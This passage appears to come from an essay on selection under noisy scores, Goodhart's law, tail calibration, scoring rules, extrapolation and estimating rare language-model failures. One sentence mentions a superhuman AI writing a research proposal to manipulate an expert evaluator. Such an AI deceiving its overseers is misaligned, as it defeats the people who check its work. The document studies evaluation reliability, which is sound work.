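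Gui and colleagues prove the general result for bounded true values and normal errors whose spread varies with the value. As the score rises, the expected true value approaches the value whose errors have the largest spread, which may be the best, the worst or one in between. In the logarithm of the probability, the effect of the spread grows with the square of the score, while the effect of the true value grows only in proportion to the score, so the spread always outweighs it at high enough scores. This helps the user if the good answers are the noisier ones. But if the error is proportional to the size of the outcome, and the worst possible loss is larger than the best possible gain, the highest scores eventually belong to the worst outcomes. Selecting by score is then worse than choosing at random, which cannot happen when the error is independent of the true value.

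Independence therefore matters a great deal, but a critic on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, called it implausible. The critic argued that the usual worry about Goodhart's law is that a measure behaves differently in different domains. A smiling face is usually a good sign that a person is happy, but not in a world full of lifelike dolls. An expert can usually judge a research proposal, but perhaps not one that a superhuman intelligence has written to manipulate the reader. The error in these cases does not behave like random noise unrelated to the true value.

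Thomas and Kwa had conceded the main point in the post itself. They expect more complicated plans to have larger effects, good or bad, and to be harder to evaluate, so value and error would vary together. Occasionally this could help, since a formal proof is easy to check. They said they chose to study what happens when selection favours noise because earlier work had already covered how pursuing one goal can damage another, and because they found it more surprising that selection could fail even when error is independent of value. They think the failures they left out are probably more important overall.

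One of the authors still hoped that something similar would hold without independence, for example if the error were light-tailed at every true value. Kwa found a counterexample in which the true values are standard normal. If every case has a normal error with variance 4, the expected true value is a fifth of the score and grows without limit. Suppose the error is then removed from every case whose true value lies outside the range from −1 to 1. The scores become more accurate, and no case has a larger error than before. But a case outside that range now needs a true value of 10 to score 10, and such cases are so rare that nearly all high scores come from the mediocre cases that still have errors. At a score of 10, the expected true value drops from 2 to about 0.56. Kwa thought it would fall to zero as the score rises. It actually approaches 1, the upper edge of the noisy range, so it still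 no longer grows without limit. Selecting high scores worked before the errors were removed partly because the best cases were as likely as any others to be overrated.

High scores can also mislead when the evaluator is unbiased. Thomas and Kwa ask readers to construct an evaluator whose errors average zero at every true value but whose top scores belong to terrible cases. In their solution, the evaluator scores every good case correctly. For a bad case, the error is equally likely to be hugely positive or hugely negative, and it grows as the case gets worse. A case with a true value of −5 gets a score of 25 half the time. True values of 25 are so rare in this example that a case with a score of 25 is almost certainly bad. As the score threshold rises, the average true value of the selected cases falls without limit.

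### Success and luck

Some researchers believe human careers show the same pattern. *A normative theory of luck* (2023) describes a 1991 model by the organisation theorist James March, in which firms compete for first place. Each firm's performance comes from a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. As the number of competitors grows, the winner is increasingly likely to be the firm with the highest variance, whatever its mean. Firms can also choose their variance. A weak firm has the most to gain from a gamble because it could not finish first otherwise, so competition can itself make bad cases noisier.

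Denrell and Liu (2012) went further, with a model in which the most successful performers have lower expected merit than the group just below them. People in the model differ in merit and in how strongly early success feeds on itself, as when a song climbs the charts because it is already on them. Merit varies less than the strength of this feedback because earlier rounds of selection have removed the weakest performers, leaving survivors with similar merit. Most people at the very top got there through a lucky start and strong feedback. Those just below relied less on luck and have the highest expected merit. As in the example where one answer in ten had a wider error than the rest, expected merit can fall at the very top even if luck does not favour the less able, as long as some people are exposed to much more luck than others. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) report a related effect, in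 which the average skill of those who survive selection first rises and then falls, even though skill is unrelated to risk-taking.

Liu analyzed 8,297 acts on the US Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008 and found that those with a top-20 hit reached only about 40th to 45th place on average with their next single. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best expected result. A second single is another noisy outcome, not a direct measure of talent. But the fame from a top-20 hit should help the next release, so the reversal is hard to explain by anything that carries over from one single to the next.

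The evidence on income is less direct. Keuschnigg and colleagues (2023) found that the highest earners had lower average cognitive ability than people who earned somewhat less. This does not establish that the top earners were worse at their jobs, because job performance also depends on other things.

The downturn can come below the highest scores. *A normative theory of luck* also reports an exploratory survey in which academics judged the impact of published papers. Among moderately highly cited papers, particularly in management research, more citations could go with lower judged impact, but the most cited papers did not show this reversal. The researchers suggest that a mediocre paper with a famous author or a fashionable topic can get moderately many citations, while a better paper with an unlucky start gets slightly fewer.

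## How can reliability be checked where cases are few?

In the examples so far, the error distribution was given. A real user has only a record of past predictions and outcomes, and must judge from it whether to believe the next extreme prediction. Weather forecasters have the best-developed methods for this. They often predict a probability distribution instead of a single number. Tomorrow's forecast might give a 50% chance of less than 2 mm of rain, a 90% chance of less than 10 mm and a 99% chance of less than 25 mm. Statisticians write F(v) for the stated probability that the outcome V will be at most v.

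### Calibration over all cases

To check many such forecasts at once, a statistician looks up where each outcome fell within its own forecast. If 10 mm of rain falls on the day above, F(V) is 0.9. This number is the probability integral transform, or PIT. If the forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the PITs should be below 0.1, half should be below 0.5, and so on:

P(F(V) ≤ u) = u for every u between 0 and 1.

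A histogram of the probability integral transforms (PITs) should be flat. Too many values near 0 and 1 mean the forecasts are too narrow, and a hump in the middle means they are too wide.

A flat histogram can hide errors that cancel out, as an example from Allen and colleagues shows. Suppose the outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. On half the days, chosen at random, the forecaster says it is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and on the other days anywhere between 0 and 2. Her low forecasts give PITs spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and her high forecasts give PITs spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so the histogram is flat. But the outcome exceeds 0.9 on 10% of days, while she gives this a 5% chance on half the days and a 55% chance on the others, or 30% on average.

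She would fail a stricter standard, which requires that whenever a forecaster issues a particular distribution, the outcomes follow it. Forecasts that meet this standard also give the correct probabilities for extremes. But checking it directly would require many outcomes for each distribution issued, and most forecasters rarely issue exactly the same distribution twice.

### Occurrence and severity

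Allen and colleagues therefore propose testing the tail separately. They choose a high threshold t and check whether outcomes exceeded it as often as the forecasts implied, and by as much. The check on frequency uses the occurrence ratio,

P(V > t) / E[1 − F(t)].

In practice, this ratio is the number of outcomes above t divided by the sum of the stated probabilities of exceeding t. A ratio above 1 means that the forecasts understated the probability of exceeding t. For the forecaster who alternates between two ranges, the ratio at 0.9 is one third.

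The check on severity uses only the cases where V exceeded t, and rescales their PITs:

Z = (F(V) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t)).

Suppose a forecast gave a 4% chance of more than t and a 1% chance of more than the amount that fell. Then Z is 0.75, because three quarters of the probability that the forecast placed above t lay between t and the outcome. Among the cases above t, the values of Z should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. Forecasts are tail calibrated if, as t rises towards the largest possible outcome, the occurrence ratio approaches 1 and the distribution of Z approaches this even spread.

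Neither check is enough alone. A forecaster who states ten times the true probability for every amount above t gets the shape of the tail right, so Z is evenly spread, but she predicts ten times too many extremes. Allen and colleagues illustrate the opposite failure with a "misinformed forecaster", whose occurrence ratio is perfect.

Rain gives a concrete version of their example. Suppose a town's daily rain follows an exponential distribution whose mean is small on calm days and large on stormy ones. The forecaster understands the climate but bases her forecasts on the weather chart for a distant town with the same climate and unrelated weather. If the mean varies moderately between days, the overall chance of more than t mm in a day is (1 + t/4)⁻⁴, so more than 18.5 mm falls on one day in a thousand. Because the two towns have the same climate, her stated chance of this also averages one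 in a thousand, and the occurrence ratio is exactly 1 at every threshold.

In this town, more than 18.5 mm of rain usually means a stormy day, and on such days the rain exceeds that threshold by 7.5 mm on average. The forecaster is looking at a chart of ordinary weather somewhere else, and her forecasts imply an average excess of only 1.3 mm. About 63% of the outcomes above the threshold fall in the top tenth of her forecast tail, and this share approaches 100% as the threshold rises. Over all days, 16% of outcomes fall in the top tenth of her forecasts. An ordinary PIT histogram would therefore show that her forecasts are wrong, but not how wrong they are on the worst days.

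Passing both checks does not make a forecast informative. A forecaster who issues the town's long-run distribution every day is tail calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide whether to evacuate tomorrow. Allen and colleagues suggest repeating the checks within groups of cases, such as calm and stormy conditions, which would reveal this problem. However, each group contains fewer extremes than the full set of cases.

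One test of the checks used 81,548 one-day-ahead rain forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe. The raw forecasts consisted of 51 runs of a weather model, so they gave zero probability to any amount above the wettest run. Two statistical corrections turned the runs into smooth distributions, and both gave well-calibrated forecasts overall. One used the logistic distribution and the other the generalized extreme value distribution, which statisticians developed for maxima. The logistic version was about 1% more accurate by a standard measure, so an ordinary evaluation would have favoured it. But its tail was far too light at thresholds of 10 and 15 mm, roughly the 99th and 99.5th percentiles.

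The extreme value version was much better, though not flawless. At 15 mm it easily passed the severity test (p = 0.83) but narrowly failed the occurrence test (p = 0.04), and at 10 mm it failed the severity test (p = 0.01). These tests assume that cases are independent, but neighbouring stations often share a storm, so the evidence against this version is probably weaker than the p-values suggest. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026) applies the same two conditions to forecasts of record temperatures.

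### How many cases does a check need?

About 400 of the European cases exceeded 15 mm, but few users have that many extreme cases. Suppose a forecaster repeatedly states a chance of 1 in 1,000, and a user wants to know whether this is right to within a factor of two.

A rate estimated from k independent events has a relative uncertainty of about 1/√k. The 95% range, calculated on a logarithmic scale, extends a factor of two each way when 1.96/√k equals the natural logarithm of 2, which gives k = 8. This approximation is rough for such small counts, and an exact calculation gives about 12 events. At a stated chance of 1 in 1,000, observing 12 events takes about 12,000 cases, or 33 years of daily forecasts. Estimating the rate to within 10% would take more than 400 events and more than 400,000 cases. A stated chance ten times smaller requires ten times as many cases.

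Overstated danger is harder to detect than understated danger. If a model predicts a chance of 1 in 1,000, a one-sided test at the 5% level with 10,000 cases detects the error about 84% of the time when the true chance is twice as high, but only 44% of the time when it is half as high. A record with no events is weak evidence, because 1,000 cases would pass without an event 37% of the time if the true chance were 1 in 1,000, and 14% of the time if it were twice that.

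All this assumes independent cases, so stations that share a storm or a heatwave count for less than their number suggests.

### What scoring rules miss

To compare forecasters, statisticians usually use a scoring rule, which gives each forecast a penalty based on the outcome, and then average the penalties. A scoring rule is proper if, on average, no forecast can beat the true distribution. The continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, is a popular proper rule:

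CRPS(F, V) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{V ≤ z})² dz.

The term 1{V ≤ z} equals 1 if the outcome was at most z and 0 otherwise, so at every level z the formula compares the stated probability with what happened.

Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no proper scoring rule can be relied on to detect a wrong tail. Under any such rule, a forecast with the wrong tail can get an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution.

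The proof is short. Let G be the true distribution and H one with a heavier tail. The forecaster issues a mixture M, made of G with weight 1 − λ and H with weight λ. However small λ is, nearly all of the mixture's probability far enough out comes from H, so its tail is wrong. Now imagine that outcomes really followed M. Because the rule is proper, M would then do at least as well as G. But a share 1 − λ of those outcomes would come from G, so any advantage G has on them must be cancelled by its losses on the remaining share λ. The expected penalty for issuing M when the truth is G therefore exceeds the minimum by at most

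λ/(1 − λ) × (the amount by which H beats G when outcomes follow H),

and this shrinks to zero with λ.

Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution, but a forecaster mixes in a Student's t with three degrees of freedom, giving it a weight of one in a thousand. Her expected CRPS is worse by about one part in 60 million, yet she puts the chance of an outcome above 6 at about 4,700 times its true value. Counting outcomes above 6 would work better than comparing CRPS, but it would take about 650,000 cases. Her forecasts imply about three such outcomes in that many cases, so seeing none would count against her.

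Allen and colleagues show that using several scoring rules together does not solve the problem. But the theorem concerns behaviour in the limit, and many users care about a specific level, such as the amount of rain exceeded once in a thousand days. Scoring rules can in principle handle such high quantiles, as Brehmer and Strokorb point out, but the small number of cases makes this difficult in practice.

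### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the extreme cases keeps ordinary ones from swamping them in an average, but it lets a forecaster do better by exaggerating. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma. In their simulation, which used forecasts of a single number, a badly biased forecaster beat an ideal one on the largest outcomes. The problem is just as bad for probability forecasts.

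Suppose a river floods on 10 days out of 100, and nobody can tell in advance which days. Each day, a careful forecaster gives a 10% chance of flooding and an alarmist gives 90%. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, counting a flood as 1 and no flood as 0. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Average over all 100 days | Average over the 10 flood days |
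|---|---|---|
| Careful (10%) | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Alarmist (90%) | 0.73 | 0.01 |

Scoring only the flood days removes the alarmist's 90 false alarms from the record. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* notes that this encourages exaggerated warnings, because they go unpenalized when no extreme event occurs and earn praise when one does. Forecasters who give no warning are blamed when an event occurs. After the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, killed 309 people, a court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, though they were acquitted in 2015.

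Restricting a proper score to extreme outcomes makes it improper. A forecaster then gets the best expected score by taking the true distribution, deleting everything below the threshold and scaling up the rest, which amounts to forecasting that an extreme event is certain.

Threshold-weighted scores keep every case but compare probabilities only above the threshold:

twCRPS(F, V) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{V ≤ z})² dz, taken over z from t upwards.

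When the outcome is below t, the second term is 1 throughout, and the score adds up (1 − F(z))². Any probability the forecaster placed above t then worsens her score, so false alarms count. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) adopted this score in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* because some earlier comparisons of weather models had looked only at cases where an extreme occurred.

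Lerch and colleagues applied three versions of the CRPS to their simulated forecasters, with the threshold at the 95th percentile of outcomes. They also included a forecaster that has no information about individual cases and always issues the long-run distribution.

| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, top 5% of outcomes only | Threshold-weighted CRPS, all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.018 |
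| Long-run distribution only | 0.57 | 1.48 | 0.019 |
| Biased upwards | 2.05 | 0.79 | 0.575 |

The threshold-weighted score detects the biased forecaster, but it barely distinguishes the ideal forecaster from one who knows nothing about the specific case. For the US inflation forecasts, using this score removed the absurd finding that models predict inflation a year ahead better than in the current quarter.

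Weighting cannot make up for missing data, however. If no outcome in the test set exceeds t, every case contributes only (1 − F(z))², and the forecast with the lightest tail scores best, whatever the true distribution. Lerch and colleagues found that, in samples of 100 outcomes from a heavy-tailed distribution, statistical tests increasingly favored a normal forecast over one whose tail was closer to the truth as the threshold rose.

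*Comparing tail forecasts* (Coelho, 2026) shows that this difficulty is general. The difference between the scores of two high-quantile forecasts is known in advance unless the outcome exceeds at least one of them. The number of these exceedances is therefore the effective sample size, and a year of 250 trading days contains only about six at the 97.5% level. On the other days the less cautious forecast always scores better, so a standard significance test tends to favour it when exceedances are scarce. Coelho tested loss forecasts for seven stock indices in 250-day windows. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious forecast, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the days outside the window, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

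### Language models and runaway growth

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of forecasters. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had up to 29 language models forecast series of numbers by giving five quantiles, from the 10th to the 90th percentile. They correlated each model's accuracy, measured by CRPS, with its rank on an index of general capability, so a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

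On measures of success in a computer strategy game, the correlation was +0.67 at the shortest horizon and −0.42 at the longest. It was also negative at long horizons for several series that grow faster and faster and may then collapse:

| Series | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated epidemics | −0.62 |
| Simulated straight-line growth with a similar crash | +0.61 |
| US measles, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |
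| COVID-19 cases in 60 countries | −0.54 |
| US house prices from 2005, 36 months ahead | −0.67 |
| Prices in 12 hyperinflations | −0.59 |

The straight-line series suggests that a crash alone does not cause the reversal. Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation series knowing that the growth had ended, so these series are weak evidence of how often models would fail this way in everyday use. The measles result is better evidence because it covers every usable season before the vaccine.

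The Brier score at a single threshold gave the opposite result on the same forecasts. For the four game measures that often decline, the correlation over all horizons was −0.51 by CRPS and +0.50 by the Brier score at the median outcome. For measles 16 weeks ahead, the Brier correlation was positive at all nine thresholds tested, from the 10th to the 90th percentile of outcomes.

For example, two forecasters each give a 20% chance of more than 200 cases of a disease, and 100 occur. Both have a Brier score of 0.04 at a threshold of 200. But the first spreads her 20% evenly between 200 and 400 cases, and the second between 200 and 400,000. The range above 200 adds a penalty of 2.7 to the first forecaster's CRPS and about 5,300 to the second's.

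More capable models tended to raise their 90th percentile to follow the growth, while their 10th percentile hardly moved relative to the outcomes. When Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the study, forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, its output included the possibility that a currency reform would stabilize them. Its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

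The more capable models had poor CRPS, but they were better calibrated in the tail. Outcomes should fall below a 90th percentile 90% of the time. On average across the models, they did so 61% of the time in the game and only 21% of the time for measles at 16 weeks. The more capable models came closer to 90%, but their misses were larger. Merrill and colleagues attribute the poor CRPS to routine cases, where the outcome stayed far below the raised 90th percentile. For measles, this can apply to only about a fifth of forecasts, so a minority of very large overestimates probably drove the result. Whether those overestimates matter depends on the decision. A hospital that needs to know whether it will run out of beds can reasonably judge forecasts by their score at that threshold, but an agency that buys vaccine in proportion to the forecast would overspend whenever the forecast was too high.

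Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date changed the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. It made no difference for hyperinflation, although the models correctly identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. The correlations are imprecise because they rest on fewer than 30 models, many from the same companies. For the game, the 95% interval runs from −0.72 to −0.02. A more controlled comparison of four versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a similar result. Larger size and further training each made the long-range errors worse.

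### Training for the tail

Ordinary scores depend very little on the tail, so training a model on them does little to make its tail forecasts accurate. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, found direct evidence of this in three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 weather stations, mostly in the UK. They trained the same neural network 100 times on the CRPS, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had nearly the same CRPS and overall calibration, but above 12.5 metres per second, roughly the 97.5th percentile, some were reasonably calibrated and others were badly miscalibrated. A developer who trains one network and checks only its average score therefore can't tell whether it is calibrated in the tail.

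Wessel and colleagues then changed what the models were trained to minimize. One version added a penalty for tail miscalibration, measured as the average distance from perfect agreement in a combined check of occurrence and severity. Another added the threshold-weighted CRPS. They tried both versions on the neural network, a simpler linear model and a more flexible generative model. The table gives the percentage improvement on later data, and negative numbers mean the results got worse.

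| Model | Added to the training objective | Tail calibration | Overall calibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Tail penalty | 65 | −187 | −4.77 |
| Linear | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 45 | −14 | −0.09 |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2 | −16 | −0.12 |
| Neural network | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49 | 10 | −0.11 |
| Generative | Tail penalty | 57 | −42 | −0.98 |
| Generative | Threshold-weighted CRPS | 49 | 1 | −0.15 |

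The tail penalty nearly tripled the linear model's overall calibration error (the −187% figure), but that error was small to begin with, so the harm was smaller in absolute terms than the benefit. Even so, the threshold-weighted CRPS seems the better choice, because it achieved close to half the possible improvement in the tail in every model with almost no loss of accuracy. For the neural networks, the tail penalty mainly helped the runs that had started out badly calibrated, and it could make calibration slightly worse where the tail was already reasonable.

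The researchers also tried penalizing only errors in severity. This improved the severity check but made every other measure much worse, because the models were no longer penalized for getting the frequency of high winds wrong. The researchers wanted to use a threshold higher than 12.5 metres per second, but too few cases exceeded one.

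## What justifies a prediction outside the range of the data?

All of these checks need at least a few outcomes in the tail. There are no outcomes beyond the largest case on record, so a prediction in that range depends on the analyst's assumptions about how the pattern continues.

### Two curves through the same data

Suppose a power company has records of electricity demand for days between 20 and 35 degrees. Demand rises by 2 units per degree, from 100 units at 20 degrees to 130 at 35. One engineer expects this linear trend to continue above 35 degrees. Another points out that demand rises because people switch on air conditioners, and that above 35 degrees nearly all the air conditioners will already be running. Her curve matches the first engineer's up to 35 degrees and then levels off towards 140 units.

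| Temperature | Demand if the line continues | Demand if it levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 120 | 120 |
| 35 | 130 | 130 |
| 40 | 140 | 136 |
| 45 | 150 | 139 |

The two curves fit every past day equally well. Ten more years of records from days below 35 degrees would average out noise but would not help the company choose between them.

*Engression* (Shen and Meinshausen, 2023) measures the ambiguity of extrapolation as the largest possible gap, at a given distance outside the training range, between two curves that agree everywhere inside it. The gap depends on which curves the analyst is willing to consider. If they are all straight lines, the gap is zero. If the slope can be anything up to L in either direction, the gap at distance δ is 2Lδ. For example, if the data end at 35 degrees, where demand is 130, and the limit is 2 units per degree, demand at 45 degrees could be anywhere from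 110 to 150. If the analyst knows only that the curve rises, the gap has no limit.

A model can fit well inside the range of the data and still predict badly outside it. In *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, Pfister and Bühlmann (2024) fitted straight lines to two simulated data sets, one with a straight underlying relation and one with a curved relation. The lines fitted both data sets about equally well, with typical errors of 0.31 for the straight relation and 0.30 for the curved one. Outside the range of the data, only the line for the straight relation predicted well.

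Some assumptions behind extrapolation are much better supported than others. Pfister and Bühlmann give the example of using gravity measurements from a laboratory to calculate the energy needed to launch a rocket. This extrapolation relies on a well-tested physical law. Doctors who want to know how a drug tested on adults will affect infants have no such law. Without a known mechanism, analysts usually assume either that one formula describes the whole curve or that some property of the data, such as smoothness or a repeating pattern, continues outside the observed range.

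### What models do by default

Most software returns a prediction for any input, so every model makes some assumption about the region outside its training range, even if nobody chose it. A linear model continues its line, and anyone who extends a trend line for AI capability into next year relies on the same assumption. A decision tree divides the inputs into ranges and predicts the average outcome in each, so it gives the same prediction for every input beyond its last dividing point. Random forests average many trees, so their predictions also stay constant outside the training range.

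Shen and Meinshausen compared these defaults on data from a cubic curve, with training inputs between −2 and 2. For example, if the outcome is V = z³ and the inputs z are spread evenly over that range, the true value at z = 4 is 64, but the best-fitting straight line predicts 9.6 and a tree predicts slightly less than 8.

Their neural network fitted the training data almost perfectly but behaved arbitrarily outside it. They also cite a proof by Dong and Ma that two neural networks can agree perfectly on the training distribution and differ starkly on a wider one. In a test on air pollution data, Shen and Meinshausen trained networks to predict one pollutant from another, using only the lowest quarter of the readings. They varied the number of layers from three to nine and trained each version ten times from different random starting points. Beyond the training range, the networks' predictions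 diverged widely, and they diverged more as the number of layers grew.

These defaults can be useful. A tree never predicts an outcome beyond those in its training data, which rules out absurdly large numbers, and disagreement among several neural networks can indicate that a case is unlike the training data. *Progression* (Buriticá and Engelke, 2024) reports that researchers who model insurance losses and fire risk often choose a flat prediction above the largest observation, or leave such cases out. For the power company, though, a flat prediction of 130 units at 45 degrees would be too low on either engineer's curve.

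Models can succeed outside familiar conditions. Van Velthoven and colleagues found that AI weather models still outperformed a physics-based model in heat that broke local records. But such success has to be shown, because accuracy inside the range of the data does not imply it.

### The generalized Pareto distribution

Flood engineers often face a simpler problem, because they want to know how large outcomes can get and have no input to predict them from. For this problem, extreme value theory offers an assumption with some mathematical backing. The backing is a result about the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold. It is similar to the result that averages of many independent quantities tend towards a normal distribution, almost regardless of what the quantities are.

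For most distributions in common use, there is a scale σ, which may depend on the threshold t, such that as t rises towards the largest possible outcome,

P(V − t > yσ | V > t) → (1 + γy)^(−1/γ) for every y ≥ 0.

The limit is the generalized Pareto distribution, and its shape parameter γ describes the tail. If γ is positive, the tail falls off like a power of the outcome, as in Student's t with three degrees of freedom, where γ = 1/3. If γ is zero, the limit is the exponential distribution, with tail probability e^(−y). The normal and Laplace distributions have γ = 0, but so do some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the lognormal. If γ is negative, outcomes have a maximum, which is σ/|γ| above the threshold.

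Engineers use the theorem to estimate return levels. The 100-year return level is the level that outcomes exceed once in 100 years on average. If outcomes exceed t on average m times a year, the T-year return level is

t + (σ/γ) × [(mT)^γ − 1],

or t + σ ln(mT) when γ = 0. Suppose a town gets more than 50 mm of rain on two days a year, and σ is 10 mm. The table gives its return levels for three values of γ.

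| γ | 10-year level | 100-year level | 1,000-year level | A day with more than 150 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 73 mm | 83 mm | 89 mm | never |
| 0 | 80 mm | 103 mm | 126 mm | once in 11,000 years |
| 0.2 | 91 mm | 144 mm | 229 mm | once in 120 years |

The town's records would hardly distinguish these cases. Twenty years of data would contain about 40 days above 50 mm. The three values of γ imply that about 13, 15 and 16 of those days would exceed 60 mm. With 40 such days, the standard error of an estimate of γ is about 0.16, so an estimate of zero would have a 95% range from roughly −0.3 to 0.3. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 400 such days, or 200 years of records.

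A lower threshold would supply more days, but the theorem describes what happens as the threshold rises, and the approximation can be poor at any threshold that leaves enough data. Buriticá and Engelke point out that the normal distribution approaches its limit very slowly. On the entrance exam, marks above 700 exceed 700 by an average of 37. An analyst who assumed that these excesses already followed the limiting exponential distribution with that average would overstate the chance of a mark above 900 by a factor of 3.4 and above 1,000 by a factor of 26.

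The threshold must also be high enough that most outcomes above it have the same cause as the largest ones. If thunderstorms caused every wet day in the town's records, but a tropical cyclone arrives once in 200 years, the excesses above 50 mm include no cyclone rainfall.

### Using noise to see past the edge

Predicting from an input, such as temperature, outside the range of the data requires extrapolating a curve. Most regression models assume that V = g(z) + η, where g(z) is the typical outcome at input z and the noise η is added to that outcome. The outcomes then contain information about g only at inputs in the data. Engression, a method proposed by Shen and Meinshausen, instead assumes that V = g(z + η), so the noise is added to the input before g is applied.

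For example, a farmer puts up to 100 kg of fertilizer per hectare on test plots, but differences in the soil make each plot behave as if it had received up to 20 kg more or less. The spread of yields on the 100 kg plots then shows the yields for anything from 80 to 120 kg. Averaging would hide this information, so engression trains a neural network to generate the full distribution of outcomes at each input. When the outcome is a single number, the training objective is equivalent to the CRPS.

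The guarantee requires g to be smooth, curved, and either always rising or always falling, and the noise to be symmetric and never exceed some maximum. With unlimited data, engression then recovers g exactly for inputs that exceed the largest one in the data by up to that maximum, which means up to 120 kg in the example. More noise extends the range. Ordinary regression has no such guarantee under the same conditions. But engression's guarantee covers a shorter range for high outcomes than for typical ones. If the soil differences are spread evenly between −20 and 20 kg, engression can predict the median yield up to 120 kg but the 95th percentile only up to 102 kg.

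If the noise is added to the outcome rather than the input, the guarantee no longer applies. Shen and Meinshausen prove that, with a quadratic curve and data at only two input values, engression then predicts along the straight line through the two average outcomes. If the true curve is z + z² and the inputs are 1 and 2, it predicts 14 at z = 4, where the true value is 20. They consider this a reasonable fallback, since ordinary regression can fit infinitely many quadratics to data at two inputs. An analyst can partly check the assumption that noise enters through the input, because such noise makes outcomes scatter more where the curve is steep, but the check works only inside the range of the data.

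### Comparing ranks instead of units

Buriticá and Engelke's method, progression, converts inputs and outcomes to a scale of rarity to make their relation simple near the edge of the data. In the upper tail, a converted value rises by the same amount each time the share of more extreme cases halves. If the outcome always rises with the input and there is no noise, an input in the top thousandth produces an outcome in the top thousandth, however curved the relation is in its original units. The converted outcome then equals the converted input, V\* = z\*.

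With noise, they assume that the median of V\* approaches az\* plus a term that grows more slowly, with a between −1 and 1. In practice, they treat the slower term as a constant and fit a straight line, giving more weight to cases near the input of interest. They then convert predictions back to the original units using generalized Pareto tails for both input and outcome. If the original relation is linear and the input and noise are both normal, a equals the squared correlation, so the method allows for regression to the mean.

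Buriticá and Engelke prove that the relative error of the predicted median shrinks to zero as the threshold where extrapolation begins moves outward, for inputs up to a limit that depends on the tails. The result covers many kinds of curve and noise, provided the noise does not have a much heavier tail than the curve's values. A small relative error can still be a large absolute error, since 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. They believe that a guarantee on absolute error would require tighter limits on how far to extrapolate.

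The relation must also reach its final form within the range of the data. If it changes at 35 degrees and the records stop there, converting to ranks does not reveal the change. Uncertainty about γ also makes the method's predictions uncertain. With several inputs, the method extrapolates each one's effect separately and adds the results, which is also how polygenic scores combine the effects of genetic variants.

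### Bounds instead of a single curve

Pfister and Bühlmann calculate the range of values a curve could take, assuming it behaves no more extremely outside the data than inside. In the simplest version, its slope outside the data stays between the lowest and highest slopes inside. If demand in the company's records rose by between 1 and 3 units per degree and reached 130 units at 35 degrees, then at 45 degrees it must lie between 140 and 160. Predicting the midpoint, 150, gives the smallest worst-case squared error. Other versions apply the same limit to the rate at which the slope changes, or to higher derivatives.

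If the assumption holds, the true curve lies within the bounds. Within the range of the data, the bounds coincide with the curve, so an analyst does not need to know in advance whether a case requires extrapolation. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width of the bounds by the size of the noise to get a score for how much the extrapolation matters. If demand typically varies by 5 units between days at the same temperature, the score at 45 degrees is 20/5, or 4. They recommend caution with any single prediction when the score exceeds 1.

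But narrow bounds can still be wrong. In the original example, the slope was exactly 2 at every recorded temperature, so the bounds coincide everywhere and the method predicts 150 units at 45 degrees with no uncertainty from extrapolation. If the air conditioners reach their limit, the slope falls below any slope in the records and the true figure is 139.

### Forecasting rare failures of language models

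AI developers face the same problem when they test a chatbot on a few thousand prompts and then release it to people who send billions. Wu and Hilton studied an early version of it in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They wanted to estimate the probability that a small model, given random inputs from a known distribution, would rank one particular token (a word or part of a word) highest.

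*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes two methods for estimating how often a language model produces a rare token. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the token, then corrects for having sought them out. For the rarest tokens, it often finds none and returns an estimate of zero. The other method splits the model's internal activity on each input into a part that bears on the token and a remainder, then recombines the parts across inputs, so that 1,000 inputs yield a million combinations. It assumes that the two parts are independent, and when they are not, its estimates for rare tokens tend to be too high.

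Parulekar and Liu's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps, much as a one-in-a-billion event could be nine one-in-ten events in a row. It had less bias, but it relies on a distribution fitted to the model's internal activity. When over- and underestimates were penalized about equally, it beat the recombination method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombination method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

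In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) forecast broader kinds of failure from ordinary test prompts. For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model would fail if someone sent the prompt again. This is informative even when the test contains no failures, unlike a record of whether the model failed. They convert each probability to a score ψ = −log(−log p) and assume that the highest scores have an exponential tail, the case where γ = 0. Plotted against the score, the logarithm of the share of prompts above that score is then a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest scores and extend.

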